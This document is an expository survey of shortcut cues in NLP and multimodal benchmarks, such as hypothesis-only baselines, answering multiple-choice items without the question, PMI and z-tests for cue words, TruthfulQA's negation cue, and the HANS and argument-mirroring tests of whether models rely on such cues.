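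MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU. It added wrong answers written by a language model, raising the number of options from four to ten. Random guessing became less successful, but the probe's advantage over it grew from 14 points to 31. This fits the earlier evidence that the answer can be guessed when the right and wrong options come from different writers, although MMLU-Pro also differs from MMLU in other ways.

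TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had a similar problem after a revision. In the first version, a model could often find the right answer by picking the odd one out among four options. The second version rules out that trick by offering only two options, but the probe still reached 83%.

### How a model can answer without the question

Some ways of answering without the question are less suspect than others. Balepur and colleagues tested three possible explanations for their results.

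The first possible explanation was that the models had memorised the test. To check this, the researchers showed the question but made the options useless, for example by printing the correct answer four times, and asked for the letter of the right option. Only a model that had memorised the item could do well. Across all versions of this check, the models exceeded the majority baseline only once, and only slightly. The check would not detect memorisation if a model had seen the questions with the options in a different order.

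The second was that some options look right on their own. The researchers showed one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. They then converted the replies into a score comparable with choosing among four:

- 0.25 if the model rejected all four options
- 0 if it accepted some options but not the correct one
- 1 divided by the number of accepted options if the correct one was among them

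When a model sees the options one at a time and accepts two, one of them correct, it scores 0.5, because it would have to guess between them. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so comparing options must have helped them. On HellaSwag, however, two of the three models analysed did better when they saw one option at a time.

The third explanation was that the models worked out the missing question from the options. The researchers asked each model to write a question that fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as choosing an option directly. When the models received a random question from the test instead of their own, they did worse in 11 of 12 cases. The researchers also read 50 questions that LLaMA-2 had written for ARC and that had led it to the right answer. In 43 cases, one of the options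 answered the invented question, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. None had the same wording, which makes exact recall unlikely.

Newer models appear to do this more often. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models, most of which can write out their reasoning before they answer. All scored well above chance without seeing the question, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. The researchers then read 180 written explanations from three of the models. When a model had guessed the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of the ARC cases where it chose the right answer and 9% of those where it chose a wrong one.

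Other explanations relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In one item about exothermic reactions, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. A model correctly chose the engine, explaining that it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle. Such explanations do not reliably show how a model reached its answer. These explanations passed three standard checks, and the researchers treat them as soft evidence.

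In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) turned this distinction into a test for single items. Three models see only the options and try to choose the answer and guess the question. The tool reports a shortcut only if the models find the right answer and the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one. For example, a model might guess that a question is about recycling if the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. If it chooses the soda can because it is recyclable, it has used relevant knowledge, but if it chooses the can because it is the only drink, it has not.

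A language model also decides whether the two questions match, and it makes mistakes. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators on 82% of 271 items, whereas always answering "no shortcut" would have given 64% agreement. That is accurate enough for choosing items to review, but not for deleting them automatically. Even when a model solves an item by legitimate inference, the item doesn't test whether the model understands the question.

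A similar ambiguity affects SPR, where the classifier scored 21 points above the baseline without access to the premise. SPR's hypotheses describe the participants in an event, such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient". People are sentient and campaigns are not, regardless of the premise. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge is not strictly wrong, but the items a model can answer this way do not test inference from a premise. Their classifier also beat the best published result for SPR at the time, 80.6%, so a high score on SPR was not evidence that a model used the premise.

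### Asking for free answers instead

Designers can remove cues in the answer options by not showing the options. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which a model answers the question in its own words and a second model decides whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. This differs from the common practice of asking a language model to judge a reply without giving it the reference answer.

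The researchers first tried the method on difficult questions from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, where software can check free answers reliably. They measured how closely each scoring method agreed with the software, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Answer matching with a small model reached 0.97. A much larger model that judged the replies without a reference answer reached 0.72, and ordinary multiple choice reached only 0.26. In 85% of the errors under multiple choice, the model chose the right option but had failed to produce the right answer on its own.

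For questions with answers in ordinary language, people graded 800 replies from four models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When recent models graded replies by comparing them with reference answers, they agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Switching from multiple choice to free answers also changed the ranking of several models. On the GPQA-Diamond questions suitable for free answers, scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model reached 60%.

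*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) covers 27 models and 15 benchmarks. It reports that large models, if they could reason after seeing the answer options, tended to do significantly better than when they had to answer without options. The paper attributes the difference to information in the options.

Part of any difference between multiple-choice and free-response scores is legitimate, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. People who know a subject moderately well also do better on multiple-choice tests. Whether the difference counts as inflation depends on what the score is supposed to measure. For an assistant that has to write its own answers, the free-response format is closer to the intended use.

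Answer matching does not suit the many multiple-choice questions that make sense only with their options, such as those that ask which of several statements is true. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions, and those that remained leaned towards science and mathematics. They did not test whether a model could gain credit by replying vaguely or giving several answers at once. The method also does not remove cues in the question itself, so a dataset such as VQA, where the wording of the question often predicts the answer, would need other remedies.

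### Visual questions without the image

A model that correctly answers a question about a picture without seeing it may be relying on general knowledge or on a regularity in the benchmark. For example, anyone who knows refrigerators can predict the height of one fairly well, but a model has to learn from the benchmark, or from similar data, that the answer to a counting question is usually "2".

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, separate the two by scoring one text-only model twice. They first ask Qwen2-7B, a language model, to answer from the question and any options alone. They then divide the test set into five folds, train the model on four of them with the correct answers but no images, and score it on the fifth. Repeating this for each fold gives every question a score. Despite the deliberately provocative title, the aim is to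 audit a benchmark before release, not to prepare a model for it. The whole procedure took about 36 minutes on one graphics processor for a benchmark of 5,130 questions.

For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gives to the correct option. For numerical questions, it reflects how close the model's answer is to the right one. The gains in the table are calculated from unrounded scores.

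| Benchmark | Before training | After training on the other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding of videos, clearly contains regularities that a model can learn without seeing the videos, while MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, seems to contain few. Yet GPT-4o, which was not fine-tuned on either test set, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images and only 34.0% of VSI-Bench's without the videos. Brown and colleagues conclude that blind success on MMMU comes mostly from knowledge gained in pretraining. They do not separate general knowledge from memory of the test questions, so contamination could explain some of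 the correct answers.

A test without training can miss large differences in how easily a benchmark's answers can be guessed. Before training, Qwen2-7B did about equally badly on MMStar (24.2), whose questions were selected to require the image, and on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (25.5). Training then added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

Software generated most of the questions in VSI-Bench by filling templates with data from scanned rooms, so crowdworkers' habits do not explain the regularities in the benchmark. More than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", and objects such as dishwashers hardly vary in size. CV-Bench, also built from templates, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while bookcases are the closer object in none of their 42. A partial-input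 test detects such patterns just as it detects those left by annotators' habits, but a designer has to find out where the patterns come from before choosing a remedy, since new instructions for annotators would not remove the patterns in VSI-Bench.

A model can learn these regularities without being trained on the test set. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about rooms that do not appear in the test, then trained a video model on them. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7 to 57.1) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9 to 44.7). Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that the training had greatly improved the model's spatial understanding. To repair the benchmark, the researchers also tried removing the questions that were easiest for the text-only model to answer.

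Several details of the set-up affected the results:

- Random folds can separate questions about the same room. When the researchers kept each room's questions together, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. A second probe, which used hand-made features such as the typical size of an object, fell from 43.0 to 38.8. They recommend reporting both kinds of split.
- On CV-Bench, the untrained model often replied with a word instead of the letter of an option. The researchers gave such replies the credit expected from guessing. If they had marked them wrong, the gain would have been 18.4 points instead of 13.1, and some of it would only have shown that the model had learned the answer format.
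- Repeated runs with different folds gave gains between about 13 and 18 points on CV-Bench, while VSI-Bench scores hardly changed between runs.
- On MMMU, the small loss turned into a gain of 5.4 points when the researchers counted correct answers instead of averaging probabilities. That is about the same as the gain on MMStar, so "few regularities" is a safer description of MMMU than "none".

### Why a low score does not clear the data

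A probe may fail because it is too weak or has too little data, as Poliak's may have done on the small datasets. But even a perfect probe cannot detect a cue that depends on the part of the input it isn't given.

Feng and colleagues use two altered versions of SNLI to show that a dataset can pass a hypothesis-only test and still contain a trivial pattern. In the first, they made three copies of every hypothesis, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. A hypothesis-only classifier can only guess, because each hypothesis occurs equally often with all three labels, but a model given the premise has the answer. Testing the premise alone would reveal this pattern, so the second version hides the label across both sentences.

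They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis. When the premise contains A, for example, B in the hypothesis means entailment, F means contradiction and D means neutral. With other code words in the premise, B, D and F stand for different labels. Neither code word gives the answer by itself, so accuracy on both partial-input tests is at chance. A model given both sentences can use the code words to label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

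No annotator would insert code words, so the researchers also looked for a natural cue of this kind in the original SNLI. When they gave a hypothesis-only BERT classifier the last noun of the premise as well, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. The 4.5 percentage points amount to about 15% of the items it had previously got wrong, which researchers often call the "hard" part of the dataset.

One of these items pairs the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" with a premise about a boy smiling at the camera. From the hypothesis alone, the classifier chose entailment. When it was also given the word "camera" from the premise, it correctly chose contradiction. The three most similar training examples all had a camera in the premise, a crying child in the hypothesis and the label contradiction. In two of them, the child in the premise was smiling at the camera. Feng and colleagues regard this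 pattern as an artefact because the extra word seems useless to a person. The classifier found the answer without reading that this boy was smiling, though it may have learned something true about photographs, since people do tend to smile at cameras.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their test for visual questions cannot detect cues in the image, or in the combination of image and question. They describe a small gain as a lower bound on what a better probe might learn. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of methods for finding weaknesses in NLI data, warns that near-chance performance on part of the input does not guarantee that the data is free of cues.

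SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset about everyday situations, used this kind of test during collection to select wrong answers that a group of simple classifiers, including some that saw only part of the input, could not tell from the right answer. BERT then solved the dataset easily when given the full input. Feng and colleagues suggest that such filtering can make a dataset just hard enough to defeat the classifiers used as filters, without making it hard for a stronger model.

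## Finding the words and patterns that give the answer away

Dataset builders need to know which cues give the answer away before they can change the instructions or repair the data, and a partial-input score does not identify them. Counting how often each word occurs with each label reveals many of these cues without a model. Deciding which of them are faults is harder, because some words predict a label for good reason.

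### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label))]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a word and a label is log [p(label | word) / p(label)], where p(label | word) is the share of the word's occurrences that have the label. PMI is zero if the word and the label are unrelated, positive if they tend to go together, and negative if they tend not to. In SNLI, 58.4% of pairs with a negation are contradictions, against 33.3% by chance, so the PMI is ln(58.4/33.3), or about 0.56 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

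PMI does not account for how much evidence there is. In a dataset with three equally common labels, a misspelling that occurs only once, in a contradiction, has a PMI of ln 3 (about 1.10 nats) with that label, which is the highest value any word can have. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to the raw counts before calculating PMI for SNLI and MultiNLI. This smoothing pulls the values of rare words towards zero, so the words at the top of the list are those that occur reasonably often and are clearly associated with one label.

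### Word and length cues in SNLI and MultiNLI

The table shows some of the words that Gururangan and colleagues found to be most closely tied to each label.

| Label | SNLI | MultiNLI | What the writers probably did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, outside, instrument, animal, least | some, something, sometimes, various, yes | Replaced a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | because, popular, many, most | Added a detail or reason that the premise leaves open |
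| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, tv, cat | no, never, nothing | Negated something or described an incompatible scene |

Writers of entailed hypotheses often replaced specific wording with something more general, such as "instrument" for a guitar, "outdoors" for a beach, "person" or "human" for a man or a woman, and "at least" or "some" for an exact number. Writers of neutral hypotheses added something plausible that the premise does not settle, such as someone being tall or sad.

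Besides negations, the words that give away a contradiction include "sleeping", which is incompatible with almost any activity, and "naked", which is incompatible with any description of clothing. "Cat" is also one of these words, probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

Even the most frequent word in the lists appears in just 8.0% of the hypotheses with its label. A hypothesis-only classifier combines many such cues, so banning the top five words for each label would leave most of the problem in place.

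PMI can also measure how strongly a label is associated with properties other than words, such as length. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, which gives a PMI of ln(0.5/0.333), or about 0.41 nats. About half of the hypotheses with five or fewer tokens are entailed. Length is a weaker cue in MultiNLI, possibly because its texts come from more varied genres.

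The differences in length fit the way people wrote the sentences. Adding a purpose or a detail makes a hypothesis longer, and deleting words from the premise is an easy way to write an entailed one. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect this overlap, so it has to be counted separately.

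### Testing a word against chance

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a test that considers both how strongly a word prefers a label and how often the word occurs:

z = (p − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word and label are unrelated. In a dataset with three equally common labels, p₀ is 1/3.

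Two hypothetical words, one common and one rare, show how z differs from PMI. Both occur with contradictions 90% of the time. For the common word, z is (0.9 − 0.333)/0.0236, or about 24.

| | Common word | Rare word |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 400 | 10 |
| Occurrences in contradictions | 360 | 9 |
| PMI without smoothing (nats) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PMI after adding 100 to the count for each label (nats) | 0.68 | 0.05 |
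| z | 24.0 | 3.8 |

Unsmoothed PMI is the same for both words. A z of 3.8 would be strong evidence for a single word chosen in advance, but SNLI has about 28,000 different words. If a word occurs ten times and has no connection with the labels, the exact probability that at least nine of those occurrences are in contradictions is about 1 in 2,800. If all 28,000 words were like this, about ten of them would still have at least nine occurrences in contradictions.

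To allow for this, Gardner and colleagues use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level (0.01 in their case) by the number of words tested. This raises the threshold for z to about 5. The common word passes easily, but the rare one fails. A word with only ten occurrences could not pass even if all ten were in contradictions. The table shows what share of a word's occurrences must have the same label for it to pass.

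| Occurrences of the word | Share needed to pass |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86% |
| 100 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 34% |

For very frequent words, even a tiny deviation from 33.3% is statistically significant. Gardner and colleagues found many more cues in SNLI than a PMI ranking suggests. The words "for" and "to" had the highest z for neutral pairs, and "there" had the highest for entailment. These probably reflect annotators' habits, since purpose clauses often contain "to" and many entailed hypotheses begin with "There is" or "There are".

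A model can pick up such preferences. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. A RoBERTa model trained on RTE, a much smaller NLI dataset, showed a difference of only 2.2 points for entailment.

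A one-word input is unnatural, and the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence. The words with the highest z probably also include strong cues such as "nobody", so the experiment does not show how much weaker cues matter on their own.

A sensible approach is to use z to decide whether a pattern is real, and PMI or the share to judge how large it is. However, z assumes that occurrences are independent, so if one worker uses the same phrase in 200 hypotheses, the test counts one person's habit as 200 pieces of evidence. Counting how many workers use a word with each label, and reading a few of the sentences, helps to tell a personal habit from a shared one.

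### Whether every predictive word is a fault

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language understanding task, no single word should predict the label at all. They call tasks that meet this condition competency problems. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but a competent reader knows it can also appear after "not" or in a sarcastic remark. A model that relies on the word alone has learned how often reviewers use it in each kind of review without learning how to read a sentence.

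They also explain why more data does not remove such a pattern. Suppose that in an unbiased collection, half of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive. Now suppose that when writers think of a negative review with that word, they reject it with probability r and start again. For each positive review, 1 − r negative ones remain, so the share of positive reviews is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, that share is 67%, however many reviews are collected.

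Collecting more reviews this way makes the 67% estimate more precise but does not bring it closer to 50%. Adding annotators helps only if their habits differ and cancel out. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the result resembles what human habits do to a dataset, not that people write this way.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all correlations alike. Suppose that both "pizza" and "amazing" are common in positive reviews, as in "the pizza was amazing". A reviewer could easily dislike pizza, but is much less likely to use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. Eisenstein argues that the correlations most worth removing are those like the one between "pizza" and positive reviews, where changing the word would not change the label.

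He then shows how hard it would be to remove every correlation, even from a toy language whose sentences consist of a subject, a verb such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective such as "great" or "disappointing". The table shows his model applied to equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

| Positive reviews without negation | Negative reviews without negation | Reviews with a positive adjective that are positive | Reviews with a negation that are negative |
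|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, most people write plainly ("was great" or "was disappointing"), so the adjective predicts the label. In the second, nine out of ten negative reviews say "wasn't great", so the negation predicts the label and the adjective no longer does. Both fail to predict the label only if half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negation, which is very unlikely in real text. Even then, removing "not" from a review would reverse its meaning, so a word can matter to the answer without predicting it on its own.

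Ordinary text by unbiased writers can contain words that predict the label. Counts alone cannot identify which of these words are harmful, and Eisenstein concludes that identifying them takes knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that in language tasks, features that really affect the label are more common than irrelevant ones.

Negation in NLI is still a difficult case for Eisenstein's approach because adding or removing a negation often does change whether one sentence contradicts another. He concedes that singling it out requires a further reason. One reason could be that the link between negation and contradiction depends on how the data was collected. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that the two go together in crowdsourced data but not in text people produce under more natural conditions. However,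 its evidence for this is two studies of hypothesis-only classifiers rather than a direct comparison.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words does both too little and too much. They give a training set of four short reviews:

- "very good" (positive)
- "very bad" (negative)
- "not good" (negative)
- "not bad" (positive)

Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets Gardner's condition. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and might then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Designers could also balance pairs of words, but each pair here is a whole review, so every review would have to occur with both labels and a model would have nothing to learn. The same happens in any dataset if designers balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest text. Schwartz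 and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would remove all the harmful patterns and keep the useful ones.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think that models need some of these correlations. For example, people are usually happy when they receive a gift, and the capital of Brazil is Brasília, although it was a different city before 1960. Readers rely on such defaults when a text does not say otherwise. But Schwartz and Stanovsky do not want models to use social stereotypes as defaults.

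Defaults can also make a model too confident. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." The sentence does not say whether the writer liked the film, but the model called it positive with 99.99% confidence. Three methods for estimating each word's influence on the result all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the top three words. This is only one example, but it shows why they would rather let models decline to answer or ask for more information. They accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations and can help models perform better on new data.

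The disagreement shrinks if a designer treats training and test data differently. Gardner and colleagues agree that a system meant only to sort real film reviews should use the word "amazing"; their stricter condition applies to measuring whether a model understands language. Schwartz and Stanovsky are mainly concerned with training data. A designer can leave useful defaults in the training data and still include enough exceptions in the test to expose a model that relies only on those defaults.

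The same approach helps with individual words. The link between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI would probably weaken with a different set of photographs, so there is little reason to keep it. "Animal" is less clear-cut. Gururangan and colleagues point out that a dog is an animal, and a model needs examples to learn that relation. But the word should not reveal the label when the premise is hidden, so it would be better to add neutral and contradicting hypotheses with "animal" than to delete the entailed ones.

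### TruthfulQA: from odd one out to negation

*TruthfulQA* shows how a benchmark can still contain one cue after another is removed. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) published its 817 questions to test whether language models repeat common misconceptions. They mainly wanted models to answer in their own words. To help with scoring, they wrote several correct and incorrect reference answers to each question, and many of these were paraphrases of each other.

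They also used the reference answers to make a multiple-choice version, with one correct answer and four or five incorrect ones. Originally, the score depended on the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. Later, many developers began showing models all the options at once, which let the models compare them.

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), by Alex Turner (writing online as TurnTrout), describes the resulting weakness. Turner and Mark Kurzeja used two rules that work without the question. The first eliminates any answer that would make another option correct too. For example, the options for a question about a song's real meaning include "smoking weed" and "smoking marijuana". These mean the same thing, so neither can be the only correct answer.

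The second rule is to choose the odd one out. One question asks what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake. Five of the six options involve falling in, drowning, dying or falling in love with yourself, and the sixth, which is correct, is that nothing happens.

Turner applied the rules to 256 questions. Always choosing the odd one out gave the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 22.4% for guessing. Using whichever rule left fewer options would in theory give 79.6%, although Turner warns that a logical error in the analysis may have made this figure slightly too high. In practice, a language model that applied the rules without seeing the questions was right about two thirds of the time.

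The benchmark's creators had seen a draft and released a revised version in the same week. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) gave each question only one correct and one incorrect answer. They selected the incorrect answer by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to resemble the correct one in format and length.

Evans and colleagues doubted that models had gained much from the flaw in the old version. They would have expected capable models to score higher on that version if its extra options had given useful clues, but nearly all the models they tested scored higher on the new one. This is weak evidence, because guessing gives 50% with the new version's two options and only about 20% with the old version's five or six, so scores could rise even if models had been using the odd-one-out rule. Evans and colleagues still recommended the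 new version, in case future models exploited the flaw.

With two options, neither can be the odd one out, but the probe from Chandak and colleagues scored 83%, so other cues remained. The probe was a language model, so we can't tell from its score which differences between the answers it used.

Namjoo and colleagues looked for those differences with six simple features of each answer:

- the number of negation words
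- whether the answer opens with a negation
- the share of hedging words, such as "probably"
- the number of words
- the average length of the words
- the variety of the words

A logistic regression classifier, which gives each feature a weight and adds the results, was trained and tested on 790 pairs of answers. Another 27 questions were left out because they had no designated incorrect answer. On pairs it had not been trained on, the classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly as true or false, with an AUC of 0.715. When the labels were swapped at random within pairs, the AUC averaged 0.497, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the result.

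Most of the signal came from negation. The AUC fell to 0.592 without the two negation features, compared with 0.674 without the three features for length and variety and 0.707 without hedging. Namjoo and colleagues report that 25% of the true answers and 6% of the false ones start with a negation. The table shows the three words that mattered most. The PMI and z values are calculated from the counts, with p₀ set to 0.5 because half of the answers are true.

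| Word | True answers with the word | False answers with the word | PMI with "true" (nats) | z | AUC if the word is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 195 | 49 | 0.47 | 9.3 | 0.660 |
| not | 96 | 38 | 0.36 | 5.0 | 0.690 |
| nothing | 61 | 0 | 0.69 | 7.8 | 0.693 |

"Nothing" has the highest PMI because it never appears in a false answer, but "no" has the highest z, and ignoring it lowers the AUC the most. Other negations barely help to distinguish true answers from false ones. "Never" occurs in 7 true answers and 6 false ones, and "cannot" in 13 true and 10 false. Adding 13 more words with a negative meaning, such as "without" and "hardly", changes the AUC by less than 0.0002.

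A fixed list of features is easy to interpret, but it finds only the cues on the list. The same six features gave an AUC of 0.641 on MultiNLI and only 0.591 on SNLI, although hypothesis-only classifiers are more accurate on SNLI. Those classifiers can use words such as "cat" and "sleeping", which the six features do not cover. An audit of a new dataset should also count words by label.

True answers in TruthfulQA often begin with "No" or say that nothing happens, partly because the natural way to correct a misconception is to deny it. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a general test of truthfulness should not reveal so much through the form of its answers. A model that always chose the more negative answer could score well above chance, but it would also reject true affirmative statements.

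Rewording the answers would not fully solve this, because some denials are hard to express without a negation. Designers could instead add questions where the surprising answer is "yes", such as whether a banana is botanically a berry. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the pattern, which left 476 pairs.

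## Testing whether a model relies on the artefact

A hypothesis-only classifier's score cannot show whether a model that also sees the premise uses the same cues, because the two are separate models. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that make cheating possible. A person who sees only part of each example has to cheat, but someone who sees everything may still learn the task properly. Chandak and colleagues give a similar caution about their results on multiple-choice benchmarks.

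Researchers have to test a full-input model itself to find out whether it relies on the artefact. The easiest method reuses existing test items, but it gives the weakest evidence. Stronger tests use items on which the cue leads to a wrong answer.

### Easy and hard items

Gururangan and colleagues used their hypothesis-only classifier to split the NLI test sets into easy items, which it labelled correctly without the premise, and hard items, which it mislabelled. They then trained three leading models of the time on full sentence pairs and scored them separately on the easy and hard items. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The MultiNLI figures are for test items from the same genres as the training data.

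| Model | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 92.4 | 69.4 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 92.6 | 71.3 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 93.4 | 72.7 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artefacts. The best model, DIIN, scored 72.7% on the hard part of SNLI, 20.7 points lower than on the easy part. However, a model that always agreed with the hypothesis-only classifier would score 0% on the hard part, and guessing would score about 33%, so DIIN used the premise for many of these items or found cues that the classifier had missed.

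Items may also be easy for reasons unrelated to shallow cues. In their work on BenchMarker, Balepur and colleagues found that language models given the whole question were much more accurate on items that models could also answer from the options alone. But for some of those items, the models had worked out the missing question. Accuracy was slightly lower on the items solved by a shortcut than on the rest. A large accuracy gap between easy and hard items is therefore weak evidence of shortcuts.

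The hard subset also mixes items that have no familiar cue with items whose cue points to the wrong label, such as an entailed hypothesis containing "no". A test of only misleading items gives a clearer result.

### HANS: pairs on which a shortcut fails

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built such a test for three rules they suspected NLI models of following. Under each rule, a model answers "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has a certain relation to the premise. For each rule, the table gives the number of MultiNLI training pairs that fit it, the number that contradict it, and an example pair for which it gives the wrong answer. The counts in each row include those in the rows below.

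| The hypothesis consists of | Pairs that fit | Pairs that contradict | Premise and hypothesis for which the rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the premise, in any order | 2,158 | 261 | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | 1,274 | 72 | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." |
| A complete grammatical unit of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." |

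The first rule gives the right answer for 89% of the training pairs it applies to. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not. A model can treat those as a separate pattern and keep the rule for everything else. A hypothesis-only classifier would not detect any of these rules, because applying them requires both sentences.

The resulting dataset, HANS, has 30,000 pairs generated from 30 sentence templates. The rules predict entailment for every pair, but only half of the pairs are entailed. McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that every sentence was plausible and a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it sounded odd.

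Four models trained on MultiNLI were nearly always right on HANS when the rule gave the right answer. When it gave the wrong one, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would give 50%. One of the four, BERT, scored about 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. Its best score where the rule was wrong was 49%, on pairs such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The doctor resigned". It scored 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

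HANS is also difficult for people. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in another study, while three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers were about equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). The models made almost all their mistakes on non-entailed pairs, where the rules fail, as one would expect if they followed the rules.

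The models were probably capable of learning the distinction. Other research had found that BERT represents subjects and objects well. Most of the models also did very well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, so MultiNLI alone apparently provided too little signal for them to learn it.

These results are less informative about the models' MultiNLI scores. The first rule applies to only 2,419 training pairs, or 0.6% of the training set. If the test set is similar, following the rule in this strict form can account for only a small part of a model's score. HANS also covers only the rules its designers thought of, so a model that passes it may still follow others.

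### Mirroring the cues in an argument dataset

If a dataset's design allows it, researchers can balance a cue without knowing exactly what it is. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) did this with a dataset in which a model has to choose the assumption that connects a reason to a claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google", and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google".

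The best of BERT's 20 runs reached 77%, only three points below the average for people without training. The median was 71%, and in five runs BERT failed to learn the task. Niven and Kao were suspicious because the task requires outside knowledge that nobody had supplied, such as the fact that Google is a search engine.

Niven and Kao found that "not" was a strong cue. It appeared in only one of the two assumptions in 64% of the items, and that assumption was correct in 61% of those cases. In its best runs, BERT reached 71% when it saw only the two assumptions, 75% when it also saw the reason, and 73% when it saw the assumptions and the claim. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues explain all of BERT's 77%. This argument is weak on its own because it compares best runs, and results varied widely from run to run.

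Niven and Kao's second test is more convincing. They added a copy of every item to the test set with the claim negated. The wrong assumption in each original item supports the opposite claim, so it becomes the correct one in the copy. For example, if the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct assumption is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each pair of assumptions then occurred twice with opposite answers, so a model that ignored the claim would score 50%.

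BERT averaged 50.4%, with a best run of 53.3%. Unfamiliar sentences are unlikely to explain these scores, because most of the negated claims already occurred elsewhere in the dataset. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". This is reasonable for a model trained on this dataset's 1,210 examples, but it does not show that BERT would fail with more or better data.

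### Contrast sets

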